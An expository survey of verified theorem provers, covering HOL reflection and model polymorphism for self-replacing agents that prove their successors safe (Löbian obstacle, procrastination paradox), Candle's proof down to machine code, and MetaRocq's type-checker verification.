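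Ramana Kumar and Fallenstein tried to use the tool in a larger project. *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (Revathi Kumar, 2016) describes a grant of $36,750 from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, for toy agents that use reflection principles to reason about changes to themselves. The proofs had to be about an entire simulated world, and the tool did not scale well. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) reports that its running time grows faster than linearly with the number of definitions. The simulated world, the measure of how well an agent does in it and the machinery for model polymorphism all consist of definitions that the inner logic must contain. Kumar and Fallenstein had begun an alternative library that takes as many definitions as possible as axioms.

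This seems to be the only substantial use of the tool so far. The tool's code, in the repository *hol-reflection*, builds on the sources of the CakeML project, but CakeML's own theorem prover, Candle, took a different direction. CakeML's page *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* lists the formalisations of HOL by Kumar and colleagues among the earlier work that led to Candle, but not the reflection paper. Candle's developers wanted a program that prints only valid theorems of inner HOL, and the soundness theorem is enough for that.

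## Model polymorphism in HOL4 and agents that approve their successors

Fallenstein and Kumar built the reflection tool to study programs that replace themselves with new versions. The problem comes from AI research. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, where an agent decides whether to approve the construction of another agent very much like itself. MIRI calls the wider topic Vingean reflection, the subject of a technical report by Fallenstein and Nate Soares that MIRI announced in *New report* (2015). An agent cannot work out in advance what a more capable successor will do, so it can only reason about the successor in general terms, for example from the fact that the successor acts only on proofs.

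### Where the agent needs its successor's theorems to be true

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a precise version of the argument. The paper's agent makes an observation o and chooses an action a. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of that choice, a number between 0 and 1. The agent never has to calculate this number, but it has a definition of EU that it can prove theorems about.

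The agent has a simple default policy, which might be to do nothing, and a sophisticated, untrusted program called the suggester. The suggester proposes an action a together with a proof, in a theory T, that EU(o, a) is at least as high as the expected utility of the default action. A simple verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes a, and otherwise it takes the default. As long as T proves only truths, the agent does at least as well as its default, however bad the suggester is.

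Building a successor is one more action. Suppose that a leaves behind a new agent of the same design, with its own suggester, its own default policy and a theory T′. To get a approved, the suggester has to prove that a is at least as good as the old default. The natural proof goes like this:

1. If the successor always took its own default action, the result would be at least as good as the old default. This is a claim about the environment and the new default policy, and we can assume that T proves it.
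2. By inspecting the successor's code, T proves that after any observation o′ the successor either takes its default action or takes an action a′ for which it has a proof in T′. Write φ(o′, a′) for the statement proved, "a′ is at least as good as the default after o′".
3. If the successor takes its default, there is nothing more to show. If it takes a′, then T knows that ⌜φ(o′, a′)⌝ is provable in T′. It needs φ(o′, a′) itself.
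4. So the successor does at least as well as its own default, and by step 1 at least as well as the old one.

In step 3, the agent needs "what my successor proves is true" for every o′ and a′, because it does not know which ones will come up. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) makes the same point about delegation. An agent that delegates has to affirm every judgement the other agent might make, whereas an agent that asks permission for one action needs only one judgement to be correct.

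If T′ is the same theory as T, step 3 runs into the Löbian obstacle, and T would already have to prove φ(o′, a′) for all o′ and a′. Every action would then be at least as good as the default, so the new default policy would be the worst possible policy.

Adding the missing implication to T as an axiom would make T prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares describe a further problem, using an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button at some time. The agent can press it now or wait and face the same choice again with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. The later self reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ordinary set theory (ZFC)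 cannot justify waiting by this argument, so it presses the button. A remedy for the Löbian obstacle should let the agent approve a good successor without also letting it put things off forever.

### Descending trust

The simplest remedy gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with the added axioms "if Tₙ proves φ(k), then φ(k)" for every formula φ and number k. All these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. An agent that uses T₇ can carry out step 3 for a successor that uses T₆, which can do the same for a successor that uses T₅. After seven replacements, the agent uses T₀ and can no longer make this argument.

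One can start with a larger number, and Kumar and Fallenstein use T₁₀₀ as their example. A reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, thought that repeating the step to any finite depth was an easier solution than the ones MIRI usually pursued. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, answered that unwillingness to pick a big number was never the problem. He regards the limit as a symptom of the best formal models of reasoning being unable to handle self-reference, and he wanted to understand the cause. The scheme also has a practical drawback, since whoever writes the first agent must set the number of replacements in advance, and every successor can prove less than its predecessor.

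Fallenstein and Soares thought another sequence of theories more promising. In it, Tₙ proves that what Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, for statements of the form "for every time m, a certain condition holds up to m", where a program can check the condition for each m. "Up to time m, the AI does not destroy the world" can be such a condition. The indices go up, so the agent can approve any number of replacements, but the theory still has to change with each one. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop, an agent that has to change itself at each step to stay trustworthy would want to rewrite itself whenever it examined its own code.

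### One statement for every level

Model polymorphism, an idea of Fallenstein's, keeps the logic the same at every step. The statement that the successor's proof must establish contains a variable for the number of remaining levels, and the proof must hold for every value of it.

As an example of an agent that approves its successors, Fallenstein and Kumar use an operating system that can install new versions of itself but must never overwrite a certain file. A cautious design installs an update only if it comes with a proof that it is safe until the next replacement and a comparison of the program text shows that the replacement mechanism is unchanged. The designers then have to justify the proof checker and the reflection principle only once. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin similarly proposes that when a programming language lets programs modify themselves, every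 modification should carry a proof.

The cautious design rules out improvements to the replacement mechanism. A more general design drops the text comparison and requires a proof that the new version is safe, including whatever replacement mechanism it has. But the new version may also rely on proofs, so the proof about it needs a reflection principle too. The basic reflection rule does not suffice, because it assumes a strongly inaccessible universe and the inner proof cannot make that assumption.

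Safe t v means that version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Safe 0 v means only that v behaves safely until it is replaced. If Safe 0 v holds, then Safe (t + 1) v holds exactly when Safe t w holds for every version w that v would install.

A second predicate, LCA, counts the levels in the universe. For a collection P of elements of U:

- LCA 0 P holds if P has at least as many elements as ind, HOL's infinite type of individuals.
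- LCA (t + 1) P holds if P is strongly inaccessible and has a strictly smaller subcollection Q for which LCA t Q holds.

So LCA 3 U means that U is the largest of three nested strongly inaccessible collections, with room for ind below the smallest. The replacement mechanism installs w only if it receives an inner HOL proof of

∀t. LCA t U ⇒ Safe t w.

The reflection theorem that Fallenstein and Kumar proved in HOL4 is:

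For every v, if inner HOL proves ⌜∀t. LCA t U ⇒ Safe t v⌝, then for every t, LCA (t + 1) U ⇒ Safe t v.

The proof fixes t and assumes LCA (t + 1) U. Then U has a smaller subcollection Q with LCA t Q, and because Q is small, some set in U has exactly the elements of Q as its members. Inside the quoted formula, U is only the name of a type variable, so it can stand for that set. This gives a model of inner HOL in which ⌜LCA t U⌝ is true. By soundness, the proved implication is also true in this model, so ⌜Safe t v⌝ is true there, and Safe t v follows from the correspondence between inner and outer HOL.

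The basic tool could not handle formulas that mention U, because U does not fit inside itself. Here the inner U stands for something smaller, which avoids the problem. However, Safe must not contain type variables. The model can differ slightly from one t to the next, which is roughly where the name "model polymorphism" comes from.

Unlike the basic rule, the theorem lets the inner proof assume t levels, where t is unspecified. The conclusion then requires t + 1 levels. Löb's theorem would generally rule out a conclusion that required only t.

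The weaker statement is enough because a successor has to stay safe through one fewer update. Suppose the designers want to prove ∀t. LCA t U ⇒ Safe t v₀ for the initial system v₀.

1. For t = 0, they verify v₀ directly, leaving aside what happens after a replacement.
2. For t = s + 1, they assume LCA (s + 1) U and consider any version w that v₀ would install. If the proof checker in v₀ is a faithful implementation of inner HOL, then inner HOL proves ⌜∀t. LCA t U ⇒ Safe t w⌝.
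3. The reflection theorem, with s for t, gives Safe s w.
4. Since w was arbitrary, Safe (s + 1) v₀ follows.

The theorem proved about v₀ has exactly the form that v₀ requires for w. Whoever writes w can therefore use the same argument, with the reflection theorem inside inner HOL, and w can keep a general replacement mechanism of its own.

### A chain of two replacements

Suppose v₀ installs v₁, which installs v₂, and we want all three to behave safely until something replaces v₂. This condition is written Safe 2 v₀, and it requires LCA 2 U. The whole universe, U₂, is strongly inaccessible and contains a smaller strongly inaccessible collection U₁, which contains a still smaller collection U₀ with room for ind.

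1. The designers have proved ∀t. LCA t U ⇒ Safe t v₀ in outer HOL. With t = 2, this gives Safe 2 v₀.
2. Before installing v₁, v₀ checks an inner HOL proof p₁ of ∀t. LCA t U ⇒ Safe t v₁. The reflection theorem with t = 1 uses up one level and gives Safe 1 v₁. In the model that justifies this, the U in p₁ stands for U₁.
3. Before installing v₂, v₁ checks a proof p₂ of ∀t. LCA t U ⇒ Safe t v₂. The author of p₁ could not have known p₂, so p₁ has to cover every version that v₁ might accept. It does so with the reflection theorem inside inner HOL. Since U there stands for U₁, the theorem applies with t = 0 and gives Safe 0 v₂, and the U in p₂ stands for U₀.

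| Version | Value of t | What U stands for | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | 2 | U₂ | LCA 2 U₂ | Safe 2 v₀ |
| v₁ | 1 | U₁ | LCA 1 U₁ | Safe 1 v₁ |
| v₂ | 0 | U₀ | LCA 0 U₀ | Safe 0 v₂ |

The numbers 2, 1 and 0 do not appear in p₁ or p₂. If the designers later want a guarantee for ten replacements, they assume LCA 10 U and instantiate the same theorem about v₀ with t = 10, without changing any version. Under descending trust, by contrast, the number is part of each agent's theory. All the versions here use the same logic, and v₂ can require the same kind of proof from v₃.

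According to *Vingean Reflection*, model polymorphism also avoids the procrastination paradox. Judging from the table, this is because each act of trust uses up a level and none is left at t = 0, so a version cannot defer to its successors forever.

Because of the lost level, an agent of this kind also trusts its copies about future decisions but not about the current one. Suppose it sees an exact copy of itself face the same decision and take an action, and knows that the copy takes only actions it has proved safe. Doing the same would save time, but the copy's proof guarantees one step less than the agent needs for an action it takes now. *Vingean Reflection* lists this as a problem that model polymorphism leaves open.

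### What the hierarchy assumes

For a fixed number of replacements, finitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals are enough. Concluding ∀t. Safe t v₀ requires assuming LCA t U for every t. If that assumption failed from t = 5 onwards, the theorem about v₀ would still be true, but it would not guarantee safety beyond four replacements.

Fallenstein and Kumar point out that HOL has a model in which the assumption holds for every t if one adds to ZFC the axiom that a Mahlo cardinal exists. A Mahlo cardinal is strongly inaccessible and, among other properties, has as many strongly inaccessible cardinals below it as it has elements. They say this axiom is much stronger than they need, and indeed a strongly inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many others below it would be enough. They defend the axiom by noting that it is not uncommon in set theory and that others have used it to justify definitions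 in dependent type theory, but a reader sceptical of large cardinals would still have to accept the hierarchy without proof.

The safety argument also assumes that every version has a faithful proof checker and that the definition of Safe fits the real system. The reflection theorem does not prove either assumption.

### How much of the agent existed

The HOL4 automation proves the reflection theorem for any predicate Safe t v without type variables. As of 2015, however, nobody had defined Safe for an actual self-replacing program, so the operating system remained an illustration. An external reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project noticed this and warned that the approach might fail at scale in ways that are hard to predict. The reviewer also identified a gap that non-experts might miss. The project had defined inner HOL proofs but apparently had no program inside HOL that could check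 one, and every replacement mechanism described above needs such a program. Soares agreed with the review and reported that rough edges in HOL had slowed the follow-on project.

That project was set in Botworld, a grid world in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram other robots. The plan was to build a robot with a suggester and a verifier that could turn itself into a provably safe robot of the same design, where "safe" might mean, for instance, that a certain other robot survives. By January 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein had formalised Botworld in HOL4, designed the agent and proved part of its correctness. Their library for model polymorphism was unfinished, and so was Candle, the verified HOL prover on which they meant to build.

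An agent that can receive a new suggester should be able to execute a program it holds as data, but a formal semantics and a verified implementation for this were still research topics, so Kumar and Fallenstein copied the suggester's code into the agent's program instead. The reflection tool also scaled badly to the many definitions this agent needed. Kumar estimated that finishing would take 4 more person-years, on top of more than 25 already spent on the prerequisites.

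There is no sign that anyone finished the project. Kumar, by then at DeepMind, called proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection in a HOL prover a massive undertaking in an interview with Creighton (2019), *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*. He said the team had built much of the infrastructure and had a better sense of what a prototype agent would take.

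### What MIRI wanted from it

MIRI presented the 2015 paper as an implementation of model polymorphism, which is accurate for the reflection theorem but not for an agent that uses it. MIRI said it did the work because few people had tried to model verification systems inside themselves. Fallenstein thought that theory alone might leave researchers with a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lie. The project, though unfinished, had some success in revealing those difficulties, since the problems with polymorphic constants and running times became apparent only when somebody wrote the code.

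Soares said in 2016 that the aims were to test the theory by formalising it and to push the theorem-proving community towards tools that could handle adaptive systems, which he did not expect it to develop by default. He wrote that building practical AI systems out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal".

Two reviewers on Open Philanthropy's staff doubted that the problem matters for real AI systems. One expected that an agent which reasons with probabilities, and judges its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use, would not run into it. The other expected agents to be heuristic reasoners that use logic only when it is useful. Soares agreed with most of the first objection and said that MIRI was working on a probabilistic theory. He replied to the second that heuristics which approximate something unworkable will probably not work well either. The 2014 paper gives some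 support for his reply: one probabilistic system designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle fell into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

Later work has moved towards the reviewers' kind of agent. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that Löb's theorem created serious obstacles for the proof-based approach, and they instead sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility.

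## Candle: a HOL prover verified down to machine code

Candle, the verified prover that Kumar and Fallenstein lacked in 2017, is a clone of HOL Light written in the programming language CakeML. Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Candle*, along with a HOL4 proof about the prover's machine code. Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025) published a longer journal version under the same title.

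The soundness theorem for inner HOL is about derivations, which are mathematical objects in HOL4, but a processor executes numbers that encode instructions. Candle's developers describe the prover at four levels and prove a theorem connecting each level to the one above it.

| Level | Its form in HOL4 | Theorem linking it to the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of inner HOL | a relation between contexts and sequents | – |
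| Kernel functions | HOL4 functions on types, terms and theorems | every theorem they return has a derivation |
| CakeML program | a syntax tree, with a definition of how programs run | the program computes the same results as the functions |
| Machine code | a list of numbers, with a model of the processor | the machine code behaves like the program |

### From functions in the logic to CakeML programs

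CakeML is a large subset of Standard ML. Its semantics is a HOL4 function that takes a program's state, its variables and an expression, and returns the new state and the result. One can therefore prove theorems in HOL4 about what a CakeML program does.

People who verify a program in a prover often write it as a function in the logic, prove the function correct and print it in the syntax of ML or a similar language. Myreen and Owens point out that even large projects such as CompCert work this way. The printed program looks like the function, but no theorem relates the two. Myreen and Owens's translator, which served as a model for the reflection tool's certificates, produces the program together with a theorem relating it to the function.

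Abrahamsson (2022), in *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic*, explains the method with the function add1 = λx. x + 1. Write Eval e P if the CakeML expression e evaluates to a value with property P, and let int n be the property of being the CakeML integer n. The translator works from the parts of the function to the whole:

1. For the number 1 it produces the expression `1` and the theorem Eval `1` (int 1).
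2. For the variable x it produces `x` and the theorem Eval `x` (int x), on the assumption that the program variable holds the right integer.
3. A lemma about addition, which the developers proved once, combines these into Eval `x + 1` (int (x + 1)).
4. Another lemma removes the assumption about x and shows that `fn x => x + 1` evaluates to a function value that takes the CakeML integer n to the CakeML integer n + 1, for every n.

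Recursive functions also need an induction, which the translator carries out automatically. Properties of the HOL4 function then carry over to the code. Myreen and Owens combined the certificate with an existing HOL4 proof that quicksort returns a sorted rearrangement of its input. They used the two to show that the CakeML version always terminates with such a list, provided the comparison function is transitive and total.

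HOL functions cannot change stored data or raise exceptions, but HOL Light's kernel does both. It keeps the current definitions in mutable references, and its rules raise exceptions when their input has the wrong form. Myreen and Owens therefore wrote the kernel as monadic functions. Each takes the kernel's state as an extra argument and returns the new state with a result marked as a success or a failure. Special notation hides the passing of the state, so the definitions look much like ordinary ML. The translator turns them into CakeML code that uses real references and exceptions. Type instantiation was the most complicated function in this work because it uses exceptions to backtrack.

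Kumar and colleagues proved that each monadic function returns a well-formed result if its arguments are well-formed. A term is well-formed if it is well-typed and contains only constants declared in the current context. A theorem is well-formed if inner HOL has a derivation of it in that context. For EQ_MP, for example, the proof assumes derivations of Γ ⊢ p = q and Δ ⊢ p and applies the rule of the same name to derive Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ q.

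### Running the compiler inside the logic

The CakeML compiler is also a HOL4 function that takes a program's syntax tree and returns machine code. Its correctness theorem covers every program that never gets stuck in CakeML's semantics, meaning that it never attempts a meaningless operation such as adding a number to a function. For these programs, the compiled code does only what the source program could have done, except that it may stop early when it runs out of memory.

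Translating this compiler to CakeML and compiling the result with an ordinary ML system would make it executable, but would again rely on an unverified compiler. Kumar (2016), in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, avoids this with a technique he calls proof-grounded compilation, which works as follows for a HOL4 function f.

1. The translator produces a CakeML program P and a theorem that P computes f.
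2. HOL4 evaluates the compiler function on P by ordinary inference. The result is a theorem of the form compile(P) = code, where the right side is a concrete list of numbers.
3. The compiler's correctness theorem, applied to P, relates compile(P) to P. With the equation from step 2, it becomes a theorem about the concrete code.
4. Together with step 1, this gives a theorem that the code computes f.

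When f is the compiler itself, Kumar calls the process proof-grounded bootstrapping. It produces a machine-code version of the compiler and a theorem that this code computes the function `compile`. No other compiler is involved in producing the code, so a bug in an existing ML system could affect the result only by leading HOL4 to accept a false theorem. The process is slow because HOL4 has to justify every step of a long compilation.

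Kumar's verified compiler, unlike most, covers both the parser and the encoding of instructions as numbers. However, it outputs raw machine code, which an unverified wrapper has to turn into a file an operating system can load.

### An interactive loop with a compiler in it

A prover in the LCF style must be able to run code that did not exist when its developers verified it, because users write tactics in ML and enter them during a session. Compiling the kernel functions is therefore not enough. Abrahamsson's earlier verified proof checker, which uses the same kernel, avoids this problem by reading finished proofs from files.

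Candle contains the bootstrapped compiler and calls it through a language primitive named Eval. Eval takes the syntax tree of some declarations and the current environment, which records the names defined so far and their values. It compiles the declarations, places the new machine code in the running process's memory and jumps to it. If the code finishes normally, Eval returns the extended environment. HOL Light users, by contrast, normally work in OCaml's interactive loop, which compiles their input to bytecode and interprets it.

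Candle's read-eval-print loop, the part of the program the user talks to, is itself a CakeML program. In each round it does the following:

1. It infers the types of the user's declarations and rejects them if they are ill-typed.
2. It adds declarations that print the results and read the next input.
3. It passes everything to Eval.
4. If the code raised an exception, the loop reports this and restores the previous type information. Otherwise it parses the input that the added code has read and starts again.

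Abrahamsson and his co-authors proved only that the loop never gets stuck, not that it does all this correctly. The argument about theorems requires nothing more, so they could leave the parser for HOL terms and the display of results to code that users can replace.

CakeML programmers usually show that a program never gets stuck by running the verified type inferencer on it. That did not work for Candle because Eval has no type in CakeML's type system, so the developers wrote the proof by hand. For the same reason, users cannot call Eval in their own code.

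### Why user code cannot forge a theorem

HOL Light relies on OCaml's type checker to stop user code from making theorem values without the kernel. A proof in HOL4 cannot assume this protection. CakeML's semantics hardly mentions types, and it represents a function value as code with an environment. The verified type inferencer ensures that well-typed programs never get stuck, but this does not rule out a well-typed program building a value of a protected type without the kernel.

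Abrahamsson proved that every step of a running program preserves a property of all the values in it. He calls values with this property "ok", and the property depends on the current logical context.

- A value that represents a HOL type, term or theorem is ok if it is well-formed in the sense above. A theorem value is therefore ok only if inner HOL derives it.
- Kernel functions are ok, including those that have so far received only some of their arguments.
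- Other data, such as a list or a pair, is ok if all its parts are ok.
- A function written by the user is ok if its environment contains only ok values and its code is safe.
- The references in which the kernel stores its state are not ok.

Code is safe if it neither builds values with the constructors of the kernel's types nor mentions the kernel's private output channel, which the next subsection describes. Safe code may call the kernel's functions and take theorems and terms apart by pattern matching. Eval checks the syntax of every piece of code and refuses to run any that is unsafe.

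Abrahamsson's main theorem is that if safe code can initially reach only ok values, it either runs forever or ends in a state where it can still reach only ok values. In both cases, it sends only theorems of inner HOL to the private channel.

The proof covers each kind of step a program can take in CakeML's semantics. Most steps only copy or rearrange values. The hard case is a call to a kernel function, where the call creates new terms and theorems. For example, user code might apply ASSUME, the function for the rule {p} ⊢ p, to an ok value v.

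1. The certificate theorem for ASSUME applies only if v represents a term. Being ok does not guarantee this, since the number 7 is ok too.
2. The developers therefore placed an expression at the start of ASSUME that compares v with one of the constructors for terms and ignores the outcome. In CakeML's semantics this comparison gets stuck if v is not a term.
3. The theorem is about programs that never get stuck, so v is a term. Because it is ok, it is well-formed.
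4. By the certificate theorem, the CakeML code returns the same result as the HOL4 function ASSUME.
5. By the theorem of Kumar and colleagues about that function, inner HOL has a derivation of the result. The new theorem value is ok.

The comparison in step 2 takes no time when Candle runs, because the compiler removes it as useless code. It is there only to give the proof the type information that CakeML's semantics lacks.

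The table lists some ways in which a user might try to cheat.

| Attempt | What happens |
|---|---|
| Build ⊢ ⊥ with the constructor for theorems | Eval refuses to run the code |
| Take a real theorem apart and replace its conclusion with ⊥ | taking it apart works, but putting the new one together requires the constructor |
| Define a new type that imitates the type of theorems | each new type gets its own number, and the proof shows that no later type receives the number of a kernel type |
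| Overwrite the kernel's record of definitions | user code has no access to the reference that holds it |
| Call a kernel function on a value of the wrong type | type inference rejects the code |
| Print the text "⊢ ⊥" | this works, but the text does not pass through the private channel |

The main theorem does not apply to the start of the program, because CakeML's standard library runs before the kernel, when the types of terms and theorems do not exist yet. Abrahamsson and his co-authors proved that any value created at that stage can refer only to types and references that already exist, so no such value can be a theorem or give access to the kernel's state.

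### The theorem about the machine code

The compiler's correctness theorem covers only what a program exchanges with the outside world, not the values in its memory. To connect the argument about values with the machine code, the developers gave the kernel its own output channel and a function that prints theorems to it. The output is hard to read, but the theorem and its context can be recovered from it unambiguously. For ⊢ ⊤, it also contains the definition of ⊤, the type of the constant =, and the declarations of bool and function types. Unlike with Milawa, a reader does not need the input file to know what a printed theorem means.

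The final theorem, in words, is:

If the processor model has Candle's machine code in memory and is about to execute its first instruction, then no run gets stuck, and every message on the private channel is the text of a sequent and a context in which inner HOL derives that sequent.

The theorem holds for any code the user enters, including in sessions that never end. Its proof is short once the component results are established. HOL4 evaluates the compiler on Candle's source program, the source program meets the conditions of Abrahamsson's theorem, and the compiler's correctness theorem transfers that theorem's conclusion to the machine code.

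The theorem about the machine code concludes only that inner HOL derives the sequent, so it does not need the assumption that a universe of sets exists. That assumption, is_set_theory, is needed only when one applies the soundness theorem to conclude that the sequent is valid. Gödel's second theorem does not prevent the HOL4 proof either, because a program that faithfully applies the rules of an inconsistent logic would also satisfy the theorem about the machine code.

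Validity is relative to the context. A user who asserts 0 = 1 as an axiom can prove anything, and the printed context will contain the axiom.

Much of what a reader still has to trust is the same as for Milawa on Jitawa: the processor and its HOL4 model, the operating system, HOL4 with the ML system and computer that ran it, and the HOL4 definitions, here those of inner HOL's rules and of the printed format. Four further points matter for Candle:

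- *The processor.* CakeML's developers have also compiled programs for a processor that they verified, but Candle runs on ordinary x86-64 machines.
- *Memory.* The theorem allows Candle to stop early when resources run out, so, as with Jitawa, only using the program shows that it does anything useful.
- *Input and output.* The proof works with a model of the command line and the file system. In the real program, C functions carry out these operations, and an ordinary C compiler translates them.
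- *A universe of sets.* Only a reader who wants the printed theorems to be valid, and not just derivable, has to assume one.

CakeML's semantics is not on this list because it occurs in the intermediate theorems but not in the final one. Even if the semantics misrepresented Standard ML, Candle's theorem would be unaffected.

Candle's normal display uses a printer that the user can replace, so no theorem covers it. The CakeML project tells users to call `Kernel.print_thm` instead, which writes to the private channel. By default, the C code behind that channel writes to standard output, where the rest of the program's text also appears, so malicious code could print an imitation there. Anyone checking the work of an author they do not trust should redirect the channel to a separate destination, which requires editing one C function before building Candle.

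Candle's correctness proof was done in HOL4, so Candle has not verified itself. Kumar proposed self-verification as a benchmark for theorem provers, and his approach would allow it in principle, since the proof about Candle is in higher-order logic and a HOL prover could check it. This would require porting to Candle the whole CakeML development, whose HOL4 sources came to about 100,000 lines when he wrote his dissertation. CakeML's publication list includes no such result. Its 2026 entries are about compilers for Scheme and Dafny, certified graph colouring and a program transformation.

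### Running HOL Light's library

Candle reads the same variant of OCaml syntax as HOL Light, so that existing proofs need few changes. The port was still in progress when Abrahamsson described it in 2022. At that point, Candle ran most of the scripts that HOL Light loads at startup and many from two of HOL Light's additional proof collections.

The remaining work came mostly from differences between OCaml and CakeML. CakeML lacks OCaml's built-in functions for comparing and hashing values of any type, so the developers replaced the comparisons with versions for particular types and rewrote or removed the code that used hashing. CakeML also had no record types, so they left out a few files from HOL Light's base. They wrote 285 lines to replace OCaml's library for large numbers and 250 lines for formatting output. None of this code can affect soundness, because it all lies outside the kernel.

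### A fast rule for computation

Evaluating a function inside HOL is slow. HOL Light represents the number 5 as Bit1 (Bit0 (Bit1 0)), where Bit0 n stands for 2n and Bit1 n for 2n + 1, and adds two numbers by rewriting with equations such as

Bit1 m + Bit0 n = Bit1 (m + n).

Each rewriting step matches terms, instantiates equations and makes several kernel calls. A special kernel rule for arithmetic would be faster, but developers of HOL provers avoid such additions because people trust a small kernel for its simplicity. Trust in Candle's kernel comes from its correctness proof, so its developers can add rules if they extend the proof too.

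*Fast, Verified Computation for Candle* (Abrahamsson and Myreen, 2023) adds such a rule. The user supplies a term t, theorems that describe the basic operations, and equations that define the functions in t. The rule translates t into a compact internal form, evaluates it with an interpreter that uses CakeML's own integers, translates the result back into a HOL term r, and returns the theorem ⊢ t = r.

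To fit the rule into the existing proof, Abrahamsson and Myreen had to show that every equation the rule returns is derivable in inner HOL. For example, in the case of addition, let bin(n) be the binary numeral for n, and suc(n) the term Suc (… (Suc 0)) with n successors.

1. Inner HOL derives suc(m) + suc(n) = suc(m + n) for all m and n. The proof is by induction on m.
2. It derives bin(n) = suc(n) for all n.
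3. It therefore derives bin(m) + bin(n) = suc(m) + suc(n) = suc(m + n) = bin(m + n).

For hundred-digit numbers, this derivation would be far too long to write down. But Candle does not record proofs, so the derivation only has to exist, as with Milawa's fidelity claim.

The equations that the user supplies are theorem values, so each is derivable in inner HOL by Abrahamsson's invariant. An equation such as f(x) = f(x) is a theorem, but an interpreter that used it to evaluate f would never finish. The interpreter therefore counts down from a large number. If the count reaches zero, it raises an exception and the user gets no theorem.

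Abrahamsson and Myreen compared the rule with evaluation inside the logic in three other provers.

| Test | Candle | HOL4 | HOL Light | Isabelle/HOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial of 2,048 | 11 ms | 684 s | 86.1 s | not measured |
| All primes up to 2,048 | 9 ms | 24.2 s | 83.4 s | 132 s |
| Reversing a list of 2,048 numbers 1,000 times | 0.1 s | 9.5 s | 4,203 s | 791 s |
| 1,000 steps of Conway's Game of Life on a 100-by-100 grid | 8.0 s | 568 s | 14,623 s | 1,466 s |

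Candle was faster than the next-fastest prover on each test, by about 70 times on the Game of Life and several thousand times on factorials. The comparison excludes Isabelle/HOL's faster methods, which generate and run ML code but rely on unverified translation and an unverified compiler. The tests measure only evaluation, not how quickly Candle replays ordinary HOL Light proofs.

The rule handles only first-order functions, and all data must be of one type, binary trees with numbers at the leaves. Every operation is defined for every input, much as in Milawa's Lisp, so adding a pair to a number treats the pair as zero. Each call also rechecks the theorems about the basic operations, which is wasteful for small computations such as 1 + 2.

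In *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs* (2025), Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues copied the rule into HOL4's kernel with minor changes. They also wrote a tool outside the kernel that translates ordinary HOL4 functions into the restricted form and the results back, with proofs for the translations. This made evaluating the later phases of the CakeML compiler inside HOL4 about ten times faster. This kind of evaluation produces verified binaries such as Candle's. The added rule makes HOL4's kernel larger. The soundness proof covers the rule in Candle's kernel but not the copy in HOL4, so anyone who uses the copy also has to trust that the minor changes introduced no mistake.

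## MetaRocq: Rocq's type checker verified in Rocq

Candle's kernel could do without its rule for computation, but in provers based on dependent type theory, such as Rocq and Lean, the kernel has to run programs to check proofs. Verifying such a kernel therefore raises the question of whether those programs always finish. The MetaRocq project, called MetaCoq until Coq was renamed Rocq, has verified a type checker for most of Rocq's logic inside Rocq, taking as an axiom that the programs always finish.

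### Proofs as programs

In dependent type theory, a type can depend on a value, such as vec A n, the type of lists with exactly n elements of type A. Propositions are types, and a proof of a proposition is a program of that type. A proof of A → B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "for every natural number n, P n" is a function that takes n and returns a proof of P n, and its type is written Πn:nat. P n. The proposition False is a type with no elements. The kernel checks a proof by checking that the program has the stated type.

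A type checker must decide when two types count as the same. For any x, the program eq_refl proves x = x. Rocq also accepts eq_refl as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4, because the kernel evaluates 2 + 2 to 4 and finds that the proposition agrees with 4 = 4. Types or programs that agree after evaluation are convertible, written A ≡ B, and a program of type A also has every type convertible to A. HOL Light would need several kernel calls to prove 2 + 2 = 4. Convertibility also makes computational reflection easy. Once someone has proved a decision procedure correct, eq_refl proves that it returns true on a given input, and the kernel checks this by running the procedure.

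Two terms are convertible only if evaluation can show that they are equal. If n and m are variables and S is the successor function, S n + m evaluates to S (n + m), but n + S m does not evaluate any further, because addition recurses on its first argument. The two are therefore not convertible, although induction proves that they are always equal. Tabareau, Winterhalter and colleagues (2025), in *MetaRocq*, give the example of a function that reverses a vector. It has a vector of length n + S m and needs one of length S n + m, so it contains a proof e that the lengths are equal and calls a function, coerce, that uses e to change the vector's type.

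A kernel for such a logic needs an evaluator, a conversion test, rules for user-defined data types, and checks that recursive functions terminate. HOL Light's kernel has 544 lines. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) puts Rocq's at about 20,000 lines of OCaml and 10,000 lines of C, with the C implementing a virtual machine for faster evaluation. About once a year, somebody reports a bug that lets the kernel accept a proof of False, and people were still finding such bugs in 2026. Sozeau blames programming errors and unforeseen interactions between features, and says the project has never had to blame the OCaml compiler.

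### Why normalisation implies consistency

A type theory is strongly normalising if evaluation of a well-typed program always ends, whatever order one takes the steps in. Without this property, the conversion test might never finish. Normalisation also implies that the theory is consistent:

1. Suppose some program t without free variables has type False.
2. By normalisation, t evaluates to a program t′ that cannot evaluate further.
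3. Evaluation preserves types, so t′ has type False.
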